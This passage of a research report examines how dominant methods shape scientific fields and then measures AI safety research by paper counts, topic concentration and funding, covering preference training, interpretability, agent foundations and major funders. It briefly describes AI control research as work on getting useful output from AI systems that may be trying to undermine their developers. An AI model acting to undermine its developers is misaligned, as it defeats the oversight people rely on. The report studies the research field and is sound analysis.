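But much of the neglect was reasonable. Extra grants in 1995 would not have produced cheap graphics cards, and researchers only showed in 2007 how much these could speed up training. AlexNet also needed ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures that was not available until 2009. Better funding might have brought neural networks back a few years sooner, but probably not decades sooner. Once there was clear evidence that they worked, the field switched to them in about a year, which is hard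 to reconcile with strong lock-in. People also remember neural networks because they succeeded. Nobody has a comparable list of neglected methods that researchers were right to abandon, so we can infer little from this one success about how often an unpopular method deserves support.

### How benchmarks can break up a default and create another

Koch and Peterson combined interviews, archives and publication data to explain how neural networks went from a neglected rival to the default. They give benchmarks much of the credit for this change and some of the blame. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the American military research agency DARPA, proposed funding speech recognition through a competition. Teams would test their programs on recordings the teams had not seen, and the most accurate program would win the grant. Every team would have to share its methods.

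Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", but in the first contest, in 1987, one narrowly beat a system built on explicit rules. The statistical model won decisively the next year, when five more teams took part. A simple accuracy score gave researchers a reason to drop the established approach, which years of theoretical argument had failed to do.

For the next two decades several kinds of statistical model competed, and each was popular at times. Koch and Peterson think this variety survived partly because journals and theorists valued methods that needed little data or that people could understand, as well as accurate ones. And with the computers and data of the time, most of the methods were about equally accurate.

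AlexNet ended that balance. Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers AI researchers published on each family of methods between 1993 and 2018. Papers on deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, multiplied after 2013, while output on the other families stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a field that has concentrated on a single approach. They argue that when a paper's value depends on beating the best existing score, the safest plan is to make small improvements to the method that achieved it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adopts this argument and notes that benchmarks suit deep learning because developers can reliably raise its scores with larger models and more data.

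The other families of methods lost share of publications but maintained their output. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning grew at the expense of these methods, but the publication figures do not show that the methods would otherwise have grown. Koch and Peterson also see benefits in concentration. In their view, AI progressed fastest after researchers gave up some freedom to choose their own goals, which challenges the common belief that science needs open-ended exploration to advance.

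### Did AI research cover fewer topics?

Klinger and colleagues studied the same period but measured topics instead of methods. They collected 1.84 million papers posted to the online repository arXiv up to August 2020 and identified those about AI. A statistical model then grouped words that tended to appear in the same abstracts into topics. The team removed topics made up of generic academic phrases, which left more than 550.

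They used three measures of diversity. The first was balance, which is used to calculate the effective number of topics. The second combined balance with how different the topics were, judged by how rarely they appeared in the same paper. The third added up the differences between topics, regardless of the topics' sizes. The first two measures rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. The third rose earlier and more smoothly before it levelled off.

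The field's rapid growth could have distorted these results, since 60% of the AI papers were from after 2018. Klinger's team therefore repeated the analysis with 1,000 papers from each year. They also tried a different way of finding AI papers and a different topic model. They still generally found a rise followed by a plateau, with a decline in some versions.

So topics were becoming more diverse while, according to Koch and Peterson, methods were becoming less diverse. Both findings can be correct, because a successful method can increase the variety of topics as it spreads. For example, a neural network that reads medical scans and one that translates French belong to different topics but use the same method. Klinger's team also found that topics linked to symbolic AI, and to statistical methods other than deep learning, had become a smaller part of the field.

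Klinger's team compared companies with other institutions by drawing repeated samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Papers with at least one company author were less diverse on every measure. They averaged about 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest, and the gap remained large after the researchers allowed for year, topic and number of institutions. However, the median was only one citation for company papers and zero for the others.

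MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the institutions with the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for individual institutions are very uncertain. Elite American universities also worked with companies more than most other universities did. Companies may have influenced what their partners studied, or chosen partners who shared their interests. Klinger and colleagues add that some of the variety elsewhere may be "dysfunctional", because academics may keep using older methods out of habit or because they lack the equipment for newer ones.

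### What AI tools do to other sciences

More recently, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined whether a popular method can narrow the fields that borrow it, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later published. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, from early machine learning to chatbots, and checked its choices against experts' judgments.

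Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Part of this gap may exist because more ambitious or better-funded scientists are more likely to take up new tools, but the advantages in output and citations remained in a comparison of scientists with similar early careers.

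To measure breadth, the researchers converted each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how much of that space random samples of AI papers and other papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that scientists were gathering around popular results without building on each other's work.

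The 4.63% figure is the difference in breadth between papers that used AI and papers that didn't. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the figure does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Some of the difference may arise because papers that use the same tools describe them in similar words. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

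The most useful result is that researchers' use of AI on a topic was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. A popular method may therefore draw scientists towards questions that suit it, even when grant-makers don't favour those questions.

### The amyloid hypothesis in Alzheimer's research

Alzheimer's research is the most disputed of these cases. The amyloid cascade hypothesis, which became prominent in 1992, holds that the disease begins when a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain, leading to plaques and tangles, then the death of nerve cells, and finally dementia. Critics believe that the hypothesis has deprived other explanations of money and attention. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed scientists who said that its supporters had kept their work out of leading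 journals and made it hard for them to get grants. These accounts deserve attention, but scientists whose proposals were weak might give similar ones.

Publication counts have not settled the question. *Cited references and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as two different knowledge representations* (Leydesdorff, Comins and colleagues, 2016) used the amyloid hypothesis as a test case for new software. The search found 3,558 papers, mostly on amyloid in genetically modified mice. The number published each year grew exponentially for about a decade, then more steadily. Citations per paper fell, and output dropped sharply in the last few years studied, which the researchers took as a sign that the idea was losing its appeal. But the most recent papers had had less time to collect citations, and librarians may not yet have indexed all of them. The search also left out research on rival explanations,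 so it cannot show how much attention they received.

The study did find an early paper that the field kept citing after its retraction. The researchers traced a chain of 40 papers that formed the main line of citations through this literature. *Nature* had published one of them in December 1991 and its retraction the following March. Other papers in the chain cited it 16 times, 13 of them in the years after the retraction. Some of those citations may have been critical, so the number alone does not show that scientists still believed the paper.

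By 2016, trials of drugs aimed at amyloid had been inconclusive. At least one prominent critic, Karl Herrup, was calling on the field to reject the amyloid hypothesis, although he had no alternative explanation. Supporters have had a much stronger case since late 2022, when results were reported from a trial of nearly 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's. Patients who took lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, declined 27% less over 18 months than those who took a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. That is good evidence that amyloid contributes to the disease, but the benefit is small enough that other causes could also contribute substantially.

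Even if the drug's success means the amyloid hypothesis is largely right, research on inflammation or other causes could still have received fewer resources than it deserved. Judging that would require knowing how good the rejected proposals were, which neither the trial nor the publication counts measure.

### What could carry over to AI safety

These cases suggest that a mistaken default lasts longer when it is hard to test. A single competition changed most researchers' minds about neural networks, whereas testing the amyloid hypothesis takes a large drug trial that runs for years. Some questions in AI safety are also fairly easy to test. Google DeepMind was able to compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes, and changed its research priorities soon afterwards. A company can also find out quickly whether customers like a model trained on preferences. But nobody can yet test whether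 preference training would control systems far more capable than the people judging them. If AI safety has a problem like the one critics see in Alzheimer's research, it is more likely to involve a question that is hard to test.

Azoulay's finding about deterrence could also apply to AI safety, because the biomedical subfields were about as small as some AI safety programmes, and a famous researcher can discourage newcomers without controlling any money. The percentages should not carry over. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in industry or where research needs expensive shared equipment, because insiders in those settings are more likely to take over from a departing leader. Both conditions apply to large-scale preference training but neither applies to agent foundations, so outsiders could enter agent foundations more easily if they wanted to.

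Chu and Evans's results are also weak evidence about AI safety at its present size. *Whose Safety?* covered only 2,182 papers, and a field that small may not yet have the overload of papers they describe. AI safety researchers also publish much of their work as blog posts and company reports, which citation databases often miss. Klinger's study is more relevant, because many of the same companies and universities work on AI safety. But its data end in 2020, before preference training became standard for chatbots.

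Hao's result about data may apply more readily to AI safety. Public collections of preference judgments make some questions much cheaper to study than others, as they did for Tice and colleagues. If AI safety researchers behave like natural scientists, they will concentrate on questions they can study with those collections, whatever funders say they want.

Young fields differ from established sciences most in how quickly people join. If a field grows by 50% a year, more than half of its researchers after two years are newcomers, even if nobody has left. They have spent little time on the old methods, so the difficulty of switching, which can hold back an established science for decades, has less effect on the field. But newcomers are also the most likely to be swayed by available jobs, data and famous names. The direction of a young field therefore depends more on what attracts newcomers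 than on whether its established researchers change their minds.

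## What do publication counts show about AI safety research?

If newcomers set the direction of a young field, counting their publications is one way to track it. Three datasets compiled in 2026 do this for AI safety. All three show very fast growth, but they differ on whether interpretability has grown or shrunk relative to the rest of the field. They also give quite different impressions of how large preference training is.

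### Three ways to count safety papers

One dataset covers the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026, which came too late to include. A DeepSeek language model sorted all 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety; reliability and explanation; ethics; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 as safety papers and assigned each to one of 17 topics.

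In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used a similar method on 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025. The papers came from four machine-learning conferences, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. A quick first pass kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics, and a slower second pass dropped those that treated these only as a side note. This left 2,182 safety papers in 19 topics. Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and they found no safety paper whose abstract named such a community.

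The remaining dataset counts preprints on arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Its compiler searched titles and abstracts for sets of phrases. The RLHF search also covered reward models, DPO and preference optimisation, while the interpretability search covered mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. To measure the field as a whole, the compiler ran a separate search that combined many safety phrases and counted each matching paper once.

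The two conference datasets agree closely on how fast safety research has grown:

| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of all papers | Safety papers, ten venues | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (incomplete) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

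This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the datasets overlap. Both include nearly all of the roughly 41,000 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2020 and 2025. They also use similar classes and related DeepSeek models, so they may contain the same mistakes.

Silva and Oduro checked their labels by having a model from a different family repeat part of the work. The two models agreed 98% of the time about which papers to keep in the first pass, 85% of the time about whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, and 85% of the time about which group of topics it belonged to. So the totals are fairly reliable, but a difference of a few percentage points between topics could easily come from mistakes by the classifier.

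### How concentrated is the field?

Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) make up 72% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* and 60% in the three-conference data.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
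| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1.2%) | 37 (1.7%) |
| All other topics | 240 (10.3%) | 200 (9.2%) |

For the three conferences, the effective number of topics is

N = 2,328² / (657² + 457² + … + 2²) = 5,419,584 / 888,198 ≈ 6.1

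The highest possible value would be 17. For the ten venues, the same calculation gives 4.9 out of 19.

Part of this difference arises because the two datasets divide papers differently between red-teaming and adversarial robustness (making models withstand misleading inputs). Together, these topics make up 25% of the papers in each dataset. Merging the two topics changes the effective numbers to 5.1 and 4.4, which removes about two fifths of the gap.

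To see whether the field has narrowed, we need figures for separate years, and Silva and Oduro give some for seven broad groups of topics. In 2020, 19 of the 34 safety papers were on interpretability and monitoring, six were on agent foundations, six were in three groups that deal mostly with attacking, constraining or evaluating models, and three were elsewhere. The effective number of groups was between 2.6 and 2.8, depending on how the last nine papers are divided among their groups.

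By 2025, interpretability and monitoring had fallen to 33% of safety papers, and the three groups had risen to 60%. The published totals limit how unevenly that 60% could have been divided, so the effective number was at least 3. If the three groups kept their average proportions, it was about 4.2.

By this measure, safety research at these venues became more varied between 2020 and 2025. But the 2020 figure is very uncertain, because moving three of the 19 interpretability papers into other groups could raise it to 3.6. The safest reading is that these counts do not show the field narrowing to fewer topics. They also can't show whether researchers within a topic were settling on fewer methods.

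### Agent foundations kept its output and lost its share

Agent foundations has the sharpest decline in *Whose Safety?*, from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (six of 34) to 0.6% in 2025 (eight of 1,282). The total for all six years is 37, so the four years in between averaged just under six papers a year. The programme's output at these conferences barely changed while the rest of the field grew about 45-fold.

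Some older topics in language processing shrank. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked keywords in 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. At ACL, a leading language-processing conference, papers labelled "large language models" rose from five in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been roughly flat since 2022. Work on several other traditional tasks, such as deciding which sense of a word a writer meant, levelled off or fell.

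Agent foundations was a much smaller topic to begin with. Its researchers published so few conference papers in 2020 that its share could fall to almost nothing without anyone leaving it. This is the mildest of the ways, described earlier, in which a rival can lose ground. Paper counts don't show why the programme failed to grow with the field.

### How preference training left the safety count

The preprint data show how quickly preference training spread:

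| Year | RLHF and related methods | Mechanistic interpretability and related methods | All safety phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 275 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 657 | 3,813 |
| Growth, 2021–2025 | 71-fold | 9.5-fold | 10.9-fold |
| Growth, 2024–2025 | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.7-fold |

The 71-fold increase depends on the starting year. In 2021 few people outside a handful of companies used the term RLHF, and DPO did not exist. Earlier researchers often used other names for similar work. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for "reward learning" when it mapped AI safety by grouping papers that cite one another. A search for newer terms would miss some papers that used the older names, which makes the early count too low and the growth too high. Over the last year in the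 table, interpretability grew faster than RLHF.

RLHF preprints outnumbered interpretability preprints by almost three to one in 2025. But interpretability leads in the conference data, where Silva and Oduro found 761 papers on it and 398 on alignment training over six years.

Absorption probably explains most of this reversal. A typical paper on preference optimisation offers a way to improve models' answers or make training cheaper. If the abstract doesn't mention safety, the classifier should put the paper under general machine learning. An interpretability paper can count as safety research without mentioning a danger, because the rules in *Whose Safety?* include any work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models.

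A rough calculation suggests how many papers have moved out of the safety count. The preprint search found 2,787 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2024 and 2025. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accept 20% to 30% of submissions. If a fifth of the preprints appeared at one of the ten venues, they would add up to about 560 papers, well above the 398 on alignment training of every kind. The real proportion could be higher or lower, since some preprints go to other venues and some are never published.

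Measured concentration depends heavily on how these papers are counted. If 1,000 absorbed papers on preference training were added back to the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*, alignment training would become the largest topic, with 44% of the total, and the effective number of topics would fall from 4.9 to 3.7. Counts of safety papers can therefore make a default method look smaller as it becomes more dominant.

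Absorption has not obviously changed machine learning as a whole. Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on reinforcement learning rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, with faster growth towards the end. They think demand from RLHF and research on reasoning could explain the late rise. But the conferences grew about eightfold, so reinforcement learning's share of papers only rose from 5.6% to 6.1%. If RLHF did bring in more papers on reinforcement learning, it helped the subject roughly keep pace with a fast-growing field.

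### Why the datasets disagree about interpretability

In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and monitoring started at 56% of safety papers and fell to 33%. Among preprints, there were about 20 interpretability papers for every 100 papers in the safety search in 2021, then 12 in 2024 and 17 in 2025.

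The three datasets differ on interpretability's share of papers, but the number of interpretability papers grows in all of them. In *Whose Safety?*, the share fell 23 points as the number of papers rose from 19 to 417.

Much of the rest depends on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro count robustness research as safety only when it concerns language models or AI agents, and class the robustness of narrow image-recognition systems as reliability research. That rule excludes many older robustness papers, so interpretability makes up a large part of what remains in 2020. If a looser rule added 20 robustness papers to the 2020 total and 60 to the 2025 total, interpretability's share would fall only slightly, from 35% to 31%.

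The choice of venues may also affect interpretability's share. *Whose Safety?* includes three conferences on language processing. If safety researchers there mostly study attacks on chatbots, including them would lower that share in the years when chatbots became popular. This is a guess, because the published figures do not break topics down by venue.

Keyword searches have a different problem, because they depend on what researchers call their work. Khanbayov and Kurban found 13 papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 count is less than a quarter of the 417 papers that Silva and Oduro's classifier put in its interpretability and monitoring group for that year. The two studies cover different venues, but the changing use of the word "mechanistic" described earlier probably accounts for most of the gap and some of the keyword's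 growth.

These counts are of very little use for tracking the rise and decline of sparse autoencoders. Both conference datasets treat interpretability as one topic, and the preprint search counts papers on autoencoders and probes together. That combined count rose 2.6-fold in 2025, the year Google DeepMind's team gave autoencoders lower priority. The total could have been the same even if every researcher had switched from autoencoders to probes that January.

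### What conference papers leave out

Safety researchers publish much of their work outside conferences. In 2025 the safety search found 3,813 preprints, compared with 1,282 accepted papers at the ten venues and 744 at the three conferences. The definitions differ, so these counts don't establish that conferences accepted a third of all safety research. The work published elsewhere includes some of the most influential, such as Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders and DeepMind's negative results, both published online.

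Such counts can miss some company research. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched arXiv and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found 80 safety papers from between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified 39% as improving human feedback and 24% as mechanistic interpretability, and found none on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers. The effective number of topics works out at about 4.2, out of 11 on the list.

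The category that makes up 39% of company research is much broader than preference training, because Delaney and colleagues also include debate and iterated amplification in it. A company could therefore abandon RLHF for debate without changing the figure.

Companies also keep some research private. A method that makes models both safer and more capable may be commercially valuable, and details of an attack could help people misuse a model. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep secret. Interpretability may therefore make up a larger share of the research companies publish than of all the research they do.

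Conference counts also leave out rejected papers, which matters if reviewers treat programmes differently. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 papers on a default method and 100 on a rival, and reviewers accept 30% of the first group and 15% of the second. The conference would publish 300 papers on the default and 15 on the rival, a ratio of twenty to one, compared with ten to one among submissions. The same counts could come from a field in which reviewers treat both groups equally but even fewer people work on the rival.

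Publication counts that include blog posts capture more research, but still miss private documents and early ideas. Arb Research includes blog posts in its catalogue of safety research, and admits that the catalogue mostly captures work that someone could already write a paper about. These gaps probably affect agent foundations more than preference training, since a new theory of agency may take years to become a paper.

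### Who writes papers with whom

Counts by topic also don't show whether researchers in different programmes work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined this for AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords, then a language model, to find 6,442 papers on either subject among 102,329 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, to form a network of 4,564 people.

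They report that 83% of links joined authors in the same category. To check whether this could be due to chance, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors and also rewired the links at random. The observed figure was higher than these random baselines.

The rest of the evidence is less dramatic than the paper's term "schism" suggests. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But with the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 53%, so most of that dependence comes from the network's shape, in which a few prolific authors connect nearly everyone.

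Distances in the network give a similarly mixed result. About 17% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were random. However, pairs of ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be that close, at 15%. The two fields do look separate, but more than half of the people in the network had both safety and ethics keywords in their work.

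The definition of safety is a problem here too. For papers that appeared in both studies, Silva and Oduro agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The network therefore covers a much broader group than the researchers in most of the programmes discussed so far.

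It also doesn't compare one safety method with another. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes a divide within alignment research between people who study models' behaviour and those who study their internal representations, and calls for shared conferences and terminology. If preference training and interpretability rarely share authors, ideas and people may move slowly between them. The same kind of network analysis could test this.

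*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) uses Roytburg and Miller's study to argue that conferences should separate the subareas of alignment and choose reviewers to suit each. It describes their findings as evidence about citations, but they studied co-authorship. Two groups that never write papers together may still read, cite and fairly review each other's work, so the recommendation needs other support.

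### What the counts can say about causes

Paper counts can rule out simple accounts of how preference training crowded out other research. Interpretability preprints increased more than ninefold in four years while preference training spread, and agent foundations papers continued to appear at conferences. The case for crowding out therefore depends on how much more these programmes would have grown without it.

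The estimate of how many papers agent foundations lost depends almost entirely on what one assumes. If it had kept its 2020 share of papers, it would have had about 226 in 2025 instead of eight, an apparent loss of about 218. But that assumes the other 1,000 or more papers would have appeared anyway, and in the same proportions as in 2020. If the newcomers came because they wanted to work on language models, few would have written about agent foundations in any case, and the loss could be close to zero.

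The three-conference data give some support to the second assumption. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a traceable link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026. The search missed some links, but most of the recent growth seems to come from people outside the established safety community, who are less likely to have been choosing between RLHF and agent foundations.

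A fall in a rival's output just after the default became popular might be a clue to the default's effect, but agent foundations has too few papers for this comparison. A programme that publishes about six papers a year will often publish four or eight by chance. Even if the default had reduced its output by a third, the drop would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary bad year.

Rapid growth is also a poor guide to which methods will last. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for early signs that a topic was about to surge, such as fast recent growth at several conferences. Of the 71 topics that showed this pattern in 2022, only 19 had at least tripled their annual output by 2025, though that was about twice the rate for all the topics they followed. Mechanistic interpretability showed the same pattern in 2025. A newcomer who chose the field for its growth that year could not easily have known whether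 it was becoming a lasting default or nearing its peak.

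## Where have the money and the researchers gone?

Paper counts can't show whether a default method took resources from its rivals. Grants and jobs are more direct evidence, but public records of them are patchy, and the companies that employ the most researchers publish little about what they spend on each method.

### What grants have paid for

The compiler of the preprint counts also recorded 79 AI safety grants up to the middle of 2026, worth about $764 million in total.

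| Heading in the dataset | Grants recorded |
|---|---|
| Field-building (training programmes, new institutes, funds that make smaller grants) | $326 million |
| Evaluations | $97 million |
| Mixed or unclassified | $84 million |
| Interpretability | $1 million |
| Reward modelling, which developed into RLHF | None |
| All other headings | $256 million |

Grant-makers do not appear to simply follow the default methods, which should put preference training and interpretability near the top for funding. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers per dollar as the average topic, while scalable oversight and agent foundations have fewer papers than their grants would predict. Agent foundations may look better funded than it is, because its name is fairly new, so a keyword search misses older papers.

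Philanthropists probably gave little to preference training because companies were already paying for it. But the figures for single topics are unreliable. More than half of the money went to field-building or to grants with no single topic, and some of that probably reached interpretability researchers. The dataset also has no grants for unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model), although Arb Research names several funders of it, including the MacArthur Foundation and the British and Canadian government institutes.

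About $76 million of the evaluations figure comes from government institutes in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, which also do other work. That amount includes a five-year Canadian budget and a four-year Australian one. But the dataset misses much of the philanthropic money for evaluations. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 tally based on the grants database of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, found $28 million in technical grants that year, of which 68%, or about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks. The dataset lists only $1.5 million from the same donor for evaluations across all years.

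The tally relied mostly on the names of grants, so it contains some mistakes, but it suggests that in 2024 the main donor favoured work other than preference training or interpretability. The donor's stated strategy fits this. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* lists better public knowledge of what AI systems can do among its main aims, alongside safeguards and training people. The AI companies' joint fund supports similar work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes several projects that test how far AI could help with biological or cyber attacks.

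### What companies spend

The biggest gap in the grant data is company research. Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 full-time staff working on model outputs gives an idea of its size. If each costs $500,000 a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, the total is $250 million a year. That is a third of all the grants in the dataset, which cover more than a decade. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also paid for much of the best-known interpretability research, so $1 million in grants is a very poor measure of how well funded the subject is.

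Philanthropy helped the standard method early on. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in general support, most of the $43 million it spent on technical AI safety that year. A few months later OpenAI and DeepMind published their paper on training simulated robots from human preferences. The grant supported one of the two organisations that developed the method, although it was not set aside for that work.

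Outsiders have tried to use companies' staff and publications to estimate how much they now spend on safety. According to Arb Research, safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one. DeepMind spent about £1.3 billion in 2024, excluding most of the computing for its Gemini models. If 3% of that went to safety, safety spending would be £39 million, far more than most grants.

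*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 DeepMind papers based on their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. This is weak evidence about budgets, because a short product announcement counts as much as a year of research. Anthropic may have kept its safety work at the same level while its product teams wrote more posts.

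### Dependence on one donor

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The grant dataset includes only part of its giving. It lists $177 million in individual grants from this donor across all years, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

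Coefficient committed more money in 2025 than all the government funding in the dataset, which totals about $339 million, much of it spread over several years. This casts doubt on the dataset compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

The dataset is more accurate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It records $34.9 million for 2025, while *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* gives a total of $34 million across 89 organisations, with 86% going to AI. The dataset therefore seems to have the right total but to include about $5 million for other causes.

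*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates how much each private funder gives to AI safety, including policy work. These are the five largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
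| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

When the smaller funders are included, Coefficient provided nearly three quarters of the money in 2025 and is forecast to provide about 56% in 2026. Applying the formula for the effective number of topics to funders gives about 1.8 equal-sized funders for 2025 and 2.7 for 2026. Both figures are rough, because many entries are guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. One such guess is the Longview forecast, which doubles what the organisation moved in the first half of the year.

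Conference papers give a similar picture of private donors. In the three-conference dataset, 120 safety papers acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), followed by 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. The 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve. The compilers searched for a fixed list of safety organisations and funders, so they would have missed an ordinary university grant. Coefficient's decisions matter a great deal to specialist nonprofits but probably much less to most of the academics who now publish on safety.

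Coefficient's giving depends on staff time as well as money. In a 2025 comment, Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, said that a shortage of grant-makers had held back its technical work. He added that when the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grant-maker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. The essay is partly a recruitment appeal, but Favaloro's second point is more credible because it goes against the organisation's interest in hiring.

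Coefficient Giving has since simplified its approvals, though it still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only the main investigator and one other person. This could help an unusual proposal that a committee would have watered down, but a research programme's prospects may also depend on whether one or two people find it convincing.

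### Large grants for rival programmes

In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far to Resolution, a new nonprofit working on alternatives to the standard method. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, leads the group, which combines mathematical theory with experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, any of which could fail.

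Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. Redwood is best known for AI control, which is research on how to get useful work from AI systems even if they are trying to undermine their developers.

By 2026 philanthropists were giving theoretical work more money than one would expect from its small number of papers. The standard method could still have crowded it out earlier. Debate was about eight years old when Resolution got its grant, and if large sums had arrived sooner, the programme might now have more trained people. But language models could barely argue in 2018, so some of that earlier money might have achieved little.

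Governments have also backed rival programmes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop the guaranteed-safe designs described earlier. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company gave the fund $7.5 million, bringing its total to more than £27 million. Most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

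Announced budgets are a poor measure of what researchers have received. The British, Canadian and Australian programme budgets in the dataset add up to about $255 million, a third of its total. If a government later cuts or redirects a programme, the dataset will overstate what researchers got.

Interpretability has attracted investment as well as grants. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors in 2025, almost fifty times the dataset's total for interpretability grants. The dataset also lists about $218 million of investment in four other companies that mainly work on AI security. Investors expect a return, so they will tend to favour interpretability tools that a customer might buy, and agent foundations has nothing comparable to sell.

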